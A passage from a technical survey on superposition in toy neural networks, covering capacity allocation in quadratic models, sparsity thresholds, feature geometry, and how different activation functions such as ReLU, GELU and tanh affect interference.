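The term xᵢ² − 1 has variance k − 1. The products xᵢxⱼ have variance 1, and each pair of features appears twice in the second sum. None of these terms is correlated with another, so the expected squared error is

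L = (k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum measures the network's error in the true dependence on each xᵢ². The second measures what Scherlis and colleagues call hallucinated correlations, where the output varies with the product xᵢxⱼ although the target doesn't. Raising the kurtosis gives the first sum more weight in the loss and leaves the second unchanged, so the network benefits more from representing extra features, despite the false products this introduces.

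### Why the threshold is a kurtosis of 3

Two features, each with importance 1, and one neuron are enough to show when sharing lowers the loss. If the neuron serves only one feature, the loss is k − 1. If it serves both at full strength, the loss is 4, entirely from the false product. Shortening both directions a little lowers this loss, because it weakens the product more than the signal. The best squared length is (k − 1)/(k + 1), which gives a loss of 4(k − 1)/(k + 1). This is less than k − 1, the loss without sharing, exactly when k > 3.

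The same threshold holds for any number of features. Write qᵢ for the squared length ‖Wᵢ‖². By the definition of capacity, the sum of (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² over all other features j is qᵢ²(1/Cᵢ − 1), so

L = Σᵢ [(k − 1)(qᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2qᵢ²(1/Cᵢ − 1)]

Each feature now contributes a separate term that depends only on its own length and its own capacity. All the interference between features has been absorbed into the capacities. Choosing the best length for each feature leaves

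loss of feature i = 2(k − 1)vᵢ²(1 − Cᵢ) / (2 + (k − 3)Cᵢ)

The loss from a feature is (k − 1)vᵢ² if the feature is ignored and 0 if it has a dedicated dimension. Between these values, the shape of the loss curve depends on k. At k = 3, the denominator is constant and the loss falls linearly as the feature receives more capacity. When k is above 3, the loss falls steeply and then flattens, so returns diminish. When k is below 3, the curve starts flat and then steepens, so returns increase and no feature receives a fraction of a dimension.

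The marginal value makes the difference concrete. It is

2(k − 1)²vᵢ² / (2 + (k − 3)Cᵢ)²

At k = 18, the first small amount of capacity given to a feature helps about 72 times as much as the last, so spreading capacity thinly over many features works well.

Setting the marginal values of the shared features equal gives the optimal allocation:

Cᵢ = [(k − 1)vᵢ/t − 2] / (k − 3), cut off at 0 and 1

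Here t is the same for all features and is set by the condition that the capacities sum to m. The network ignores features with vᵢ below 2t/(k − 1), dedicates a dimension to those with vᵢ above t, and shares the remaining capacity among those in between. The most important shared feature can therefore be up to (k − 1)/2 times as important as the least important one.

The derivation treats lengths and capacities as independent, which isn't true in general. Scherlis and colleagues therefore check afterwards that a suitable W exists. They prove that for any capacities between 0 and 1 that add up to m, there is a W with those capacities and with squared lengths proportional to them. The optimum for the shared features requires this proportionality.

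Rotational symmetry explains the tie at k = 3, which is the kurtosis of a normal distribution. When independent normal features have equal variance, rotating the feature space doesn't change their joint distribution. If they are also equally important, rotation doesn't change the target either, so representing m separate features works as well as representing m mixtures of all the features.

### From kurtosis to sparsity

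Kurtosis rises with sparsity, but it also depends on the values a feature takes when it is active. If a feature is nonzero with probability p and its nonzero values have mean 0 and kurtosis κ, the feature's overall kurtosis is κ/p.

If the nonzero values are uniformly distributed over a range symmetric around zero, κ = 9/5 and k = 9/(5p), so sharing requires p below 0.6. If they are always +a or −a, κ is 1 and p has to be below 1/3. If they are normally distributed, κ is 3 and any sparsity is enough. The sparsity threshold therefore depends on how the nonzero values are distributed, even within this one model.

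The fourth-moment threshold also doesn't carry over directly to the standard toy data, whose values are never negative and so have a nonzero mean. Shi and colleagues caution more generally that a threshold derived for one objective and one centred distribution needs rechecking before it is applied to others.

### Six features in three dimensions

Scherlis and colleagues drew the phase diagram for n = 6 features and m = 3 neurons. Five features have importance 1, and the sixth has a varying importance V. If the feature values are uniform and symmetric with p = 0.1, then k = 18.

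When V = 1, all six features are alike and each gets half a dimension, which gives a loss of 10.7. Dedicating the three neurons to three features and ignoring the other three would give a loss of 3 × 17 = 51, almost five times as much. When features are always active (p = 1), k is 1.8 and dedicating neurons gives a lower loss than sharing equally, 2.4 compared with 3.4.

For other values of V, as long as all six features share, the allocation formula gives

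C₁ = [57V/(5 + V) − 2] / 15

At V = 0.5, the odd feature gets 0.21 of a dimension and each of the other five gets 0.56. At V = 2, it gets 0.95 and each of the others gets 0.41. The odd feature's capacity, C₁, reaches 0 when V = 10/55, or about 0.18. Below that value, the network does not represent the feature, and the other five share all three dimensions. C₁ reaches 1 when V = 85/40 = 2.125, above which the feature has a dimension to itself and the other five share the remaining two.

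Repeating the calculation at other activation probabilities traces the boundaries of the phase diagram:

| p | Kurtosis k | Feature ignored when V is below | Feature dedicated when V is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0.53 | 1.56 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.18 | 2.125 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 0.018 | 2.46 |
| approaching 0 | approaching infinity | 0 | 2.5 |

For p above 0.6, there is no shared region, and the feature jumps from being ignored to having a dedicated dimension as V passes 1. Below 0.6, the shared region is a wedge in the diagram where the feature's capacity rises continuously from 0 to 1. Scherlis and colleagues compare the tip of the wedge to the critical point of a physical system, where a sudden transition gives way to a gradual one. They also list differences from the usual physical case, and the comparison adds no predictions.

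As features become sparser, the lower edge of the wedge falls towards zero roughly in proportion to p, so the network ignores almost no features. The upper edge never rises above (n − 1)/(m − 1), which is 2.5 here. At extreme sparsity, the network represents every feature at nearly full strength, and only the false products still cause loss. The best division then gives each feature capacity in proportion to its importance, up to a maximum of one unit, and no longer depends on p. A quadratic network therefore still gives a sufficiently important feature its own dimension, however sparse the features are.

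### Quadratic, ReLU and GELU compared

The exact solution holds only for quadratic activations. To see how much of it applies to other functions, Scherlis and colleagues computed phase diagrams numerically for quadratic, ReLU and GELU activations in two tasks. One was their own computation task, in which the network sums its hidden neurons into a single output. The other was the storage task of Elhage and colleagues, with six features in either three or five dimensions.

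In the computation task, all three functions produced similar results. With mild sparsity, the feature switched abruptly from ignored to dedicated. With greater sparsity, a region where it shared dimensions appeared between the two. Results for six features were similar in five dimensions and in three. Diminishing returns at high sparsity therefore also occur with functions other than the square, although the formula that locates the threshold is specific to the square function.

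The storage task had the same three outcomes, but in its shared region, capacity stayed close to 1/2 over a large part of the diagram instead of rising steadily, presumably because the features formed antipodal pairs. The shared region was also wider. With six features in three dimensions, a feature could still share its dimension when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. This didn't happen in the computation task or in the storage task with six features in five dimensions.

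The loss from an antipodal pair under a ReLU readout may explain the wide region. Six features fit into three dimensions as three pairs, and each pair causes errors only when both its features are active, which has probability p². Giving the important feature its own dimension would leave five features to share the other two dimensions. Five features can't all fit as pairs, so the network would have to ignore one or accept interference from single active features, and either adds a loss proportional to p. A dedicated dimension therefore reduces the total loss only if the important feature is more important than the others by a factor on the order of 1/p, or around 100 at p = 0.01. With five dimensions, the network needs only one pair and can form it from two unimportant features, so the important feature can have its own dimension without extra loss.

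Some of the difference in width may come from how importance is scaled. In the storage task, importance multiplies the squared error. In the computation task, vᵢ multiplies the feature's contribution to the output, so ignoring a feature that is ten times as important adds a hundred times as much to the loss. Squaring the computation task's boundaries makes the two scales roughly comparable, but this only raises the limit from 2.5 to 6.25, which is still less than one order of magnitude.

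It is less clear how much the activation function itself matters. Sachan's comment on "Toy Models of Superposition" stressed the differences between activation functions, while the later paper he co-wrote stresses the common shape of their phase diagrams. The paper says that some aspects of the diagram seem to depend on the nonlinearity, the model or both, but the specific differences it describes are all between tasks. It does not report how much the shared region widens or narrows when GELU replaces ReLU.

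The computation experiments also couldn't isolate the activation function, because the target changed with it. Networks with ReLU neurons had to compute sums of ReLUs, and those with GELU neurons had to compute sums of GELUs. This ensured that a network with enough neurons could solve its task exactly, so any remaining loss came from the shortage of neurons. But it also meant that a difference between two diagrams could come from the function the network used or from the one it had to compute.

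### Trained networks and the capacity budget

The allocation rule describes the best possible network. It assumes that extra capacity never increases the loss and that each allowed set of capacities can be achieved by some weight matrix W. If the first assumption holds, an optimal network uses its whole capacity budget.

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) later tested this in *Spectral Superposition* by training 3,200 storage models with a ReLU readout. The models had 1,024 equally important features, between 16 and 512 dimensions, and activation probabilities from 1 down to 0.01. The capacities added up to approximately m throughout, falling slightly short when features were very sparse. This isn't true of every W, as the two directions 45° apart show, so training had produced arrangements that waste little capacity. The result supports the budget picture for equally important features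 and a ReLU readout, but the experiment didn't test how networks with other activation functions divide the budget between features of unequal importance.

Phase diagrams from trained networks are least reliable where features are sparsest. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a check with 20 features in 20 dimensions, where every feature could have its own dimension. In the first round of training, about 8% of features still appeared to share dimensions when p was 0.05, and about 82% did when p was 0.01. This happened because the network was undertrained. Rare features appear in few batches and so produce few updates, which means they need more training steps than common ones. Unless the experimenter has ruled out undertraining, it could partly account for a wide shared region at small p.

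In the same experiments, run with up to eight features per dimension, superposition became dominant at milder sparsity when there were more features per dimension. The quadratic model doesn't predict this, because when its features are equally important, sharing begins at k = 3 however many features there are.

### What capacity leaves out

The quadratic model relies on features being independent. The squared error splits into a separate term for each feature only because the squares and products of different features are uncorrelated. If two features tend to be active together, the effect of an error in one on the loss depends on the error in the other, because the two errors may add or cancel. The general rule about equal marginal values would still hold for correlated features, but the marginal values would need to be recalculated.

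Capacity also doesn't depend on the sign of an overlap. Two unit directions have a dot product of 0.5 when they are 60° apart and −0.5 when they are 120° apart, but each feature has capacity 0.8 in both cases. Squaring removes the sign, so capacities and lengths completely determine the loss in the quadratic model. A ReLU readout affects positive and negative interference differently, so two ReLU storage models with identical capacities can have quite different losses. Training may therefore produce a few special arrangements rather than a smooth range of capacities, which is consistent with the large region where capacity stays near 1/2.

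Capacity measures dimensions rather than neurons. Rotating W doesn't change any feature's capacity, so each feature in the rotated pair from the introduction still has capacity 1. Scherlis and colleagues call a feature with capacity 1 monosemantic, meaning that some choice of axes would give it its own neuron.

In the quadratic network, the capacity allocation shows how many features get a full dimension, but any of those dimensions may be spread over several neurons. The output depends on the hidden layer only through ‖Wx‖², which stays the same when the hidden layer is rotated, so the network has no privileged basis even though it applies a nonlinearity to each hidden neuron.

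*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) instead measures capacity in neurons. In its allocation model, a growing list of features, ordered by importance, competes for a fixed supply of neurons. Each feature has a score for how well it stands out from the interference in a single neuron's output, and features above a cutoff count as having dedicated neurons. Rotating the hidden layer would change these scores, but ReLU and GELU neurons have a privileged basis, so whether a feature gets its own neuron depends on the activation function as well as on capacity.

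## The geometric arrangements that different nonlinearities produce

If six features share three dimensions equally, each has a capacity of 1/2, but this doesn't determine the angles between their directions. They could form three antipodal pairs on perpendicular axes, or they could lie along the six lines that join opposite corners of an icosahedron, where any two lines meet at the same angle. The activation function helps determine which arrangement training produces.

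### Plateaus and shapes

Elhage and colleagues trained ReLU storage models with n = 400 features and m = 30 dimensions. The features were independent, equally important and equally sparse. For each activation probability, they plotted

D* = m / ‖W‖²

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of all feature directions. This sum roughly counts the represented features, so D* is the number of dimensions per represented feature.

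D* fell unevenly as the features became sparser. It stayed near 1 at first, then near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsities, where the model stored about 60 features in antipodal pairs. The number of input features hardly mattered as long as it was much larger than m, and doubling m doubled the number of stored features.

The capacities of individual features clustered at a few more fractions, each of which matches a shape:

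| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature | Overlaps between unit directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31, −0.81 |
| Square antiprism (two parallel squares, one turned by 45°) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 0.33, 0.14, −0.33, −0.80 |

None of these shapes spans more than three dimensions, although the models had 30. Larger arrangements consisted of small shapes in perpendicular subspaces. For example, five points on a sphere can form a triangular bipyramid, which is a triangle with an antipodal pair on the axis through its centre. Elhage and colleagues found that the three features in the triangle each had capacity 2/3 and the two in the pair each had capacity 1/2, whereas equal sharing of the three dimensions would give all five a capacity of 3/5.

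### Spreading points on a sphere

These shapes follow largely from the way a ReLU readout treats negative interference. Suppose that one feature is active with value 1, the biases are zero, and every represented feature has a direction of length 1. The part of the loss that depends on the angles is then

Σᵢ≠ⱼ max(0, Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The directions are points on a sphere, and Wᵢ·Wⱼ is the cosine of the angle between two of them. Points less than 90° apart add to the loss, so minimising it spreads them out. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel one another settle on a sphere. The square antiprism is one of its solutions. Unlike electrons, which repel at every distance, these points stop repelling one another once they are 90° apart.

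This cutoff helps explain the plateau at 1/2. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can all be at least 90° apart, and reaching 2m requires m antipodal pairs on perpendicular axes. A model can therefore store at most two features per dimension without any error on inputs with one active feature.

A plane can represent five features as a pentagon, or four of them as two antipodal pairs with the fifth ignored. When p is small, ignoring the fifth feature adds about 0.33p to the loss. The pentagon without biases adds about 0.32p, because each active feature produces a false readout for its two neighbours. The pentagon's advantage is small, and more of its features interfere when they are active together, so pairs remain better until the features are quite sparse. A negative bias then improves the pentagon further. In a small example with five features of differing importance, Elhage and colleagues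 found two pairs at p = 0.2 and a pentagon at p = 0.1.

Triangles and tetrahedra also avoid errors from single active features. They store fewer features per dimension than pairs do, but their overlaps are weaker, so two features that are active together interfere with each other less.

These arrangements handle inputs with many active features poorly. Shi and colleagues point out that if all three features of a triangle are equally active, their directions cancel and the hidden vector is zero, as it is for an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with red, green and blue as the three features. A dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with values (1, 2/3, 2/3) produce the same hidden vector. If at most two of the three features can be active, every colour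 has its own hidden vector. Sparse features are rarely all active at once, so a triangle can store them well.

### Why full capacity implies orthogonal blocks

Scherlis and colleagues proved that features must separate into perpendicular groups whenever a layer uses all its capacity. The proof doesn't involve the activation function.

It builds on the bound Cᵢ ≤ ‖Peᵢ‖² from the previous section, where P is the projection onto the span of the columns of WᵀW. If the capacities add up to m, this bound must be an equality for every feature. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is an equality only when the two vectors are parallel, so

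WᵀWeᵢ = μᵢPeᵢ

for some number μᵢ. Multiplying both sides by W gives

WWᵀWᵢ = μᵢWᵢ

Each feature direction is an eigenvector of WWᵀ, which scales it by a factor μᵢ without changing its direction. Because WWᵀ is symmetric, eigenvectors with different factors are perpendicular. The features therefore fall into blocks whose members share the same factor, and features in different blocks never interfere.

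Within a block, WWᵀ stretches every direction by the same factor, μ, so the block's feature vectors form a tight frame. Each feature's capacity is its squared length divided by μ, and a block's capacities add up to the number of dimensions it occupies. This total must be a whole number, so two features can't form a block with a total capacity of 1.3, for example.

Ivanov and colleagues use these factors to find the groups in a weight matrix. In their example, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" form an antipodal pair on the perpendicular axis. The matrix WWᵀ has a factor of 3/2 in the plane and 2 on the axis, which gives capacities of 2/3 and 1/2. Reordering the features doesn't change WWᵀ, so they can find the groups without knowing which features belong together.

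The factors don't always determine the shape. With directions of length 1, both the three antipodal pairs and the six lines through opposite vertices of an icosahedron have a factor of 2 in every direction. Both arrangements use the full capacity, so both are consistent with the theorem.

### Small blocks, large blocks and shared neurons

In the quadratic network of Scherlis and colleagues, the best squared length of each shared feature is its capacity times a constant that is the same for all of them, so all the shared features belong to one large block. If six features in three dimensions are equally important, the block could still consist of three antipodal pairs, but these have no advantage over the six lines through opposite vertices of an icosahedron, because the loss depends only on lengths and capacities. If importances differ, pairs are usually impossible, because the two capacities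 in each pair would have to add up to 1.

A ReLU readout distinguishes the antipodal pairs from the icosahedron lines. Suppose we activate each of the six features in turn with value 1 and add up the squared errors on the absent features. With a linear readout and no biases, the total is 6 for both arrangements. With a ReLU, it is 0 for the antipodal pairs and at least 2 for the icosahedron lines. This lower bound holds whichever direction we choose along each line, because at least five of the fifteen overlaps between pairs of features must be positive.

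The same problem affects larger arrangements in which all directions overlap equally strongly. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that if such a tight frame has more than m + 1 directions, at most one of them can have mostly negative or mostly positive overlaps with the others. The ReLU then removes only part of the interference, and a negative bias has to suppress the rest.

Small blocks also limit how many features can interfere at once. In an antipodal pair, each feature can get interference only from the other. Scherlis and colleagues also suggest that small blocks can each have their own scale, which seems to help in the storage task, while a large block ties the length of each direction to its capacity.

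The size of the blocks limits how far neurons can specialise. If we align the neuron axes with the blocks, each antipodal pair needs only one neuron, which responds to two features. A pentagon needs two neurons, each responding to at most five features, and a square antiprism needs three, each responding to at most eight. For the six icosahedron lines, every neuron responds to at least four features whatever axes we choose, because a neuron ignores only features whose directions are perpendicular to its axis, and no plane contains more than two of the lines. In a large block with many features, neurons generally have to respond to many of them.

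Scherlis and colleagues suggest that architecture could be a way to control how many features a neuron mixes. Their evidence does not isolate the activation function, because the ReLU model stores features while the quadratic model computes a sum. The large region of capacities near 1/2 in their phase diagrams also distinguished the two tasks, so the task may matter as much as the function. Neither model has a privileged basis, so training does not push the neurons to line up with the blocks, though a researcher can choose suitable axes afterwards.

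### Features that differ in frequency

Regular shapes also depend on the features being equal. Elhage and colleagues started with five features in a plane at p = 0.05, which form a regular pentagon, and changed the activation probability of one of them. The other four moved away from it as it became more frequent and closer to it as it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed abruptly to two antipodal pairs, with the rare feature left out.

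This change happens where the two shapes have equal loss. Models did not switch easily between the shapes during training and often ended in the one with higher loss, so Elhage and colleagues trained each model several times and kept the result with the lowest loss. An irregular arrangement in a trained model may therefore be due to unequal features or unsuccessful training.

Guo and colleagues varied the frequencies of all features at once in much larger models, so that a few features were common and most were rare. The common features received more space, and in narrow models they were more likely to be represented at all.

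### Correlated features

If two features are always active together, representing them in opposite directions would weaken both readouts every time they appear. Elhage and colleagues tested this with sets of features that were either all active or all zero, and whose nonzero values were independent.

Two features that were active together took perpendicular directions when a plane held two such pairs. A plane doesn't have room for three pairs arranged this way, so the features in each pair lay side by side in a hexagon, a shape that six independent features don't form. Features that were never active together took opposite directions. In a model with two sets of ten features and ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, so the features in a set hardly interfered with one another when only that set was active.

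The hexagon appeared only when the features were very sparse, with p below about 0.05. As p increased, the pairs merged one after another, and all three had merged by about p = 0.25. A merged pair keeps the sum of its two features but loses the difference between them.

In these experiments, correlated features overlapped only when this was unavoidable. Prieto and colleagues showed that overlap can also help. The simplest case is two features that always have the same value x. If both are represented in a single dimension with weight 0.71, each readout is 0.5x + 0.5x = x, where the second 0.5x is interference from the other feature.

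More generally, suppose that m numbers are enough to determine all the features, measured relative to their averages. In the best linear model, the interference on feature i is then (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)xᵢ, which is the part of the signal that is missing because the feature's own direction is short. The squared lengths of the directions add up to m, whereas they add up to about n in an arrangement that stores every feature at full length and filters the interference with a ReLU. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, therefore favours arrangements in which interference helps.

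Prieto and colleagues looked for this effect in their ReLU models of Wikipedia passages. The models stored the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding words such as "the". With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. With 800 dimensions, the clusters were weaker unless the models used weight decay.

In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. The text has the same pattern, since January appears more often with December and February than with August. A linear decoder recovered 98% of the months' variance, so recovering these features didn't require a ReLU.

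Other words depended on both kinds of interference. The model reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames poorly when each was the only word in the input, but it explained more than half of their variance in real passages. Related words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages that contained it. When the related words appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal.

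In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover at least half of the variance for the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words required a nonlinear decoder. The figure of 522 probably overstates how many words benefit from interference, because the definition of superposition used here requires only that a word's direction isn't exactly perpendicular to all the others. A frequent word with almost a full dimension of its own can therefore count as being in superposition.

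The results of the two sets of experiments are more compatible than they seem. Elhage and colleagues gave correlated features independent values, so a pair still carried two separate numbers, and merging the two features' directions lost information. Words in text share much of their variation, so fewer dimensions can represent many of them together.

### How much of the geometry is due to the ReLU

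An experiment by Prieto and colleagues gives the clearest evidence of the ReLU's role because it compares readouts with and without a ReLU on the same data, 12 features whose correlations follow a circle. Antipodal pairs formed only when the readout had a ReLU and the model had at least six hidden dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the data determined the arrangement of the features even with a ReLU.

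The geometry also depends on scale. In their main experiment, Guo and colleagues used independent, equally important features and a ReLU, as in the experiment with plateaus, but many more features were active at once. They predicted the loss accurately by treating the represented directions as almost random. If a model with 1,000 dimensions represents all 10,000 features, the overlap between two directions typically has a size of about 0.03. Interference from 50 active features, the average in that experiment, then adds up to random noise of about 0.25, compared with an average active value of 1.

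Guo and colleagues associate regular shapes with models that have few dimensions and few active features. This doesn't fully explain the original experiment, where small shapes persisted in 30 dimensions because they occupied perpendicular subspaces. A good prediction of the loss suggests that a large model's performance may depend little on any regular pattern among the directions, though it doesn't prove that the directions are random.

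A theoretical result by Ivanitskiy and colleagues supports this. They asked how many on-or-off features can be active at once if a ReLU with a suitable bias must always identify the active ones correctly. The number grows like √m for tight frames with equally strong overlaps and like √(m/log n) for random directions, so perfect regularity improves the scaling only by the slowly growing factor √(log n).

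The evidence for regular shapes in trained networks is limited. Elhage and colleagues described the geometry as almost "too elegant to be true" and thought it was probably at least partly specific to their toy model. Ivanitskiy and colleagues mention earlier work that found equiangular tight frames in the final weight matrix of some overtrained networks, but this doesn't show how the other layers store features. For language models, Prieto and colleagues cite reports of clusters of related features and of circles for the months and the days of the week, and their word models reproduced both. Shi and colleagues add that some quantities in language models follow curved surfaces and some concepts occupy several dimensions, though nobody knows how common this is.

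Even a circle in a trained model isn't necessarily a sign of superposition. Networks that learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, arrange the numbers in a circle although the training data contains no correlations between them. The circle appears because the network represents the sine and cosine of an angle and calculates with them. Prieto and colleagues found a similar effect in a network trained to predict the relative positions of 1,000 US cities, such as whether one lies north-west of another. The cities formed a map because the network represented two coordinates. Keeping only the directions for these coordinates reduced accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing those directions reduced it to 22%. Two coordinates fit in two dimensions, so the map doesn't require any features to share a dimension.

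## GELU, SiLU, sigmoid and tanh as readouts

In an antipodal pair with weights 1 and −1 and no bias, a feature that is active with value 1 gives its partner's readout an input of −1. ReLU maps this to 0. GELU, SiLU, sigmoid and tanh map it to nonzero values, so the pair has reconstruction error even when only one feature is active.

| Readout | Output for the absent partner | Squared error of that output | Output for the active feature | Loss of the pair, unit weights | Loss of the pair, best weights |
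|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| GELU | −0.16 | 0.025 | 0.84 | 23% | 13% |
| SiLU | −0.27 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 42% | 28% |
| Tanh | −0.76 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 149% | 100% |
| Linear | −1 | 1 | 1 | 200% | 100% |

The last two columns cover inputs with one active feature, whose value varies from 0 to 1. They show the total error of both outputs as a percentage of the loss from storing only one of the two features. Storing both is worthwhile when this figure is below 100%.

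### Why longer or shorter weights don't remove the error

The storage model uses the same matrix to write and read, so each pair has only one adjustable length. If each direction has squared length q, the active feature receives q and its partner receives −q.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sorts activation functions by their symmetries. ReLU, GELU and SiLU belong to the same class, in which f(z) is z/2 plus an even function, so f(q) − f(−q) = q. A perfect pair needs f(q) = 1 and f(−q) = 0, so q must be 1. But GELU(1) ≈ 0.84 and SiLU(1) ≈ 0.73, so with either function, no length makes both outputs correct.

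Longer directions still help a little. SiLU reaches its lowest value, about −0.278, at an input of about −1.278 (*Hyperparameter selection for equation learning with biologically-informed neural networks*, 2026), then rises back towards zero as the input becomes more negative. Lengthening the directions pushes the partner's input past this minimum, but it also makes the active feature's output too large. The best compromise is a squared length of about 1.2 for GELU and 1.3 for SiLU.

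A scale factor after the activation function would solve the problem. Multiplying SiLU's input by β and dividing its output by β gives the swish function, z·σ(βz), where σ is the sigmoid. *Machine Learning* (2025) describes how swish changes smoothly from a linear function at β = 0 to ReLU as β grows without limit. In a deeper network, the next layer's weights could do the division, but in the storage model nothing follows the readout.

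Tanh has a more basic problem because it is an odd function, meaning that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). The partner's output is therefore always the negative of the active feature's output. If the active feature has value x and output t, the total squared error is (t − x)² + t², which is smallest at t = x/2, where it equals x²/2. The best linear readout of the pair has the same error, and storing only one feature has the same error on average. Without a bias, no odd function can make an antipodal pair better than a dedicated dimension on these inputs.

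### What this predicts for very sparse features

Under ReLU, the pair's loss is proportional to p², so very sparse features can share a dimension even if their importances differ greatly.

Under GELU and SiLU, the pair also has errors proportional to p, and greater sparsity doesn't remove them. If one feature is more than about 16 times as important as the other, dedicating the dimension to it works better in a GELU model without biases, however small p is. For SiLU, the threshold is about 6 times. A trained bias changes little, because GELU and SiLU output zero on an empty input only if the bias is zero or strongly negative, and a strongly negative bias would also suppress weak signals.

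Training may dedicate a dimension to a single feature more often than these limits suggest. GELU and SiLU both roughly halve inputs near zero, so if a model stores only the more important of two features, adding a small weight for the other raises the loss when the other is less than about half as important. Training can therefore stay at the dedicated solution even where a full antipodal pair would have a lower loss.

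### Sigmoid needs a large negative bias

With no bias, a sigmoid readout outputs 0.5 for every feature on an empty input, which gives a squared error of 0.25 per feature. Outputting a feature's average value, p/2, requires a bias of about −2.9 at p = 0.1 and −5.3 at p = 0.01.

The weights then have to overcome this bias of −5.3. For an active feature with value 1 to produce an output of 0.9, its weight vector needs a squared length of about 7.5. At that length, a feature with value 0.5 produces an output of only 0.18, so the sigmoid distorts intermediate values. But the partner's output drops from 0.005 to almost 0, so the pair causes no extra error on inputs with one active feature. Once training has found a suitable bias, a sigmoid should therefore allow antipodal pairs much as ReLU does.

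Tanh is only a shifted and stretched sigmoid, tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, so the two functions can do similar work in a hidden layer, where later weights and biases can undo the shift. At the output, the difference matters because a function suppresses interference where it is flat, and the correct output for an absent feature is 0. The sigmoid flattens as its output approaches 0 or 1. Tanh flattens only as its output approaches −1 or 1, and it is steepest where its output is 0, so interference there passes through almost unchanged.

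### A student comparison of six functions

Lad and Kostolansky tested these functions in *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, a student project published on the site of an MIT deep-learning course. They trained storage models with ReLU, GELU, SiLU, sigmoid, tanh and the softmax-based SoLU. They set the starting weights with Xavier initialisation, a standard method that bases the spread of the weights on the layer sizes.

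They ran three experiments. In the first, they inspected WᵀW at several sparsities for 10 features of decreasing importance in 5 dimensions. In the second, they drew phase diagrams for 2 features in 1 dimension. In the third, they compressed 200 equally important features into 20 dimensions and plotted the number of dimensions per feature against sparsity.

ReLU reproduced the results of Elhage and colleagues, including the antipodal pairs. For p below 0.1, the two features shared the dimension at every relative importance in the phase diagram. This fits the earlier calculation for ReLU, in which features that differ tenfold in importance start to share the dimension at about p = 0.16.

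GELU and SiLU gave similar results, with less sharing than ReLU when features were very sparse. Each hidden dimension usually held at most two features, one of which dominated. The phase diagrams still had large dedicated regions at high sparsity. Lad and Kostolansky suggested that these functions pick up sparse signals better. The antipodal calculation suggests instead that sharing is lower because both functions let some interference through. It also predicts less sharing under SiLU than under GELU. Lad and Kostolansky reported no such difference, but training could hide it by staying with dedicated solutions.

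Under tanh, the models behaved almost like linear ones and kept the most important features at every sparsity. The phase diagram differed from the linear one only where the two features were about equally important.

The sigmoid models showed overlaps throughout WᵀW even when features were only slightly sparse, not just among the least important features. In the experiment with 200 features, sigmoid and SoLU appeared to pack nearly 20 features into each dimension at high sparsity, while tanh stayed close to one feature per dimension.

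Only ReLU produced plateaus at 1 and 1/2 dimensions per feature. Lad and Kostolansky suggested that this was because only ReLU has a kink. A more likely reason is that ReLU outputs exactly zero for negative inputs, which the plateau at 1/2 depends on. Under GELU, an overlap of −0.5 gives a squared error of 0.024 and an overlap of −1 gives 0.025. Every negative overlap produces some error, and any arrangement of more features than dimensions has errors even when only one feature is active.

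### Two informal follow-ups

A hobbyist later extended the comparison in two projects by replacing the ReLU in existing toy-model code. One project compared 26 other functions at sparsities from 0 to 0.999. The other followed models during training and measured how flat the loss was around their weights. The hobbyist described the work as a small exploration with no predictions made in advance. Neither this work nor the student project went through peer review.

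Both follow-ups describe GELU as a softer ReLU with somewhat less superposition, which agrees with Lad and Kostolansky. In the 26-function comparison, GELU had more superposition than ReLU only when features were always active. Both follow-ups also list GELU among the functions with the most superposition. GELU may rank slightly below ReLU and still be high among the 26 functions, but there is no numerical score to check this against.

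Softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), is a smooth version of ReLU that never reaches zero. It produced some of the strongest superposition in both projects. In the 26-function comparison, the superposition affected every feature, regardless of importance, and in the training study it developed slowly.

In the training study, superposition appeared only after the largest drops in loss. Functions that ended with little superposition tended to develop it more slowly. If this pattern holds, a comparison that stops training early would exaggerate the differences between functions.

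The three projects disagree most about sigmoid:

| Function | Lad and Kostolansky | 26-function comparison | Training study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | Overlaps everywhere once features are sparse at all | Very strong and early, mainly for unimportant features, possibly because of a bug | Limited, apart from antipodal pairs |
| Tanh | Almost none | Very limited | Limited, apart from antipodal pairs |
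| GELU | Less than ReLU at high sparsity | Less than ReLU at high sparsity | Slightly less than ReLU, and later |
| Softplus | Not tested | Among the strongest | Among the strongest, but slow |
| ReLU6 | Not tested | About the same as ReLU | Little |
| Squared ReLU | Not tested | About the same as ReLU | Little |

The hobbyist suggested that the two follow-ups might differ because they used different kinds of model, but noted that this wouldn't explain the disagreement with Lad and Kostolansky, who used the same kind of model as the training study.

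### Possible causes of the disagreements

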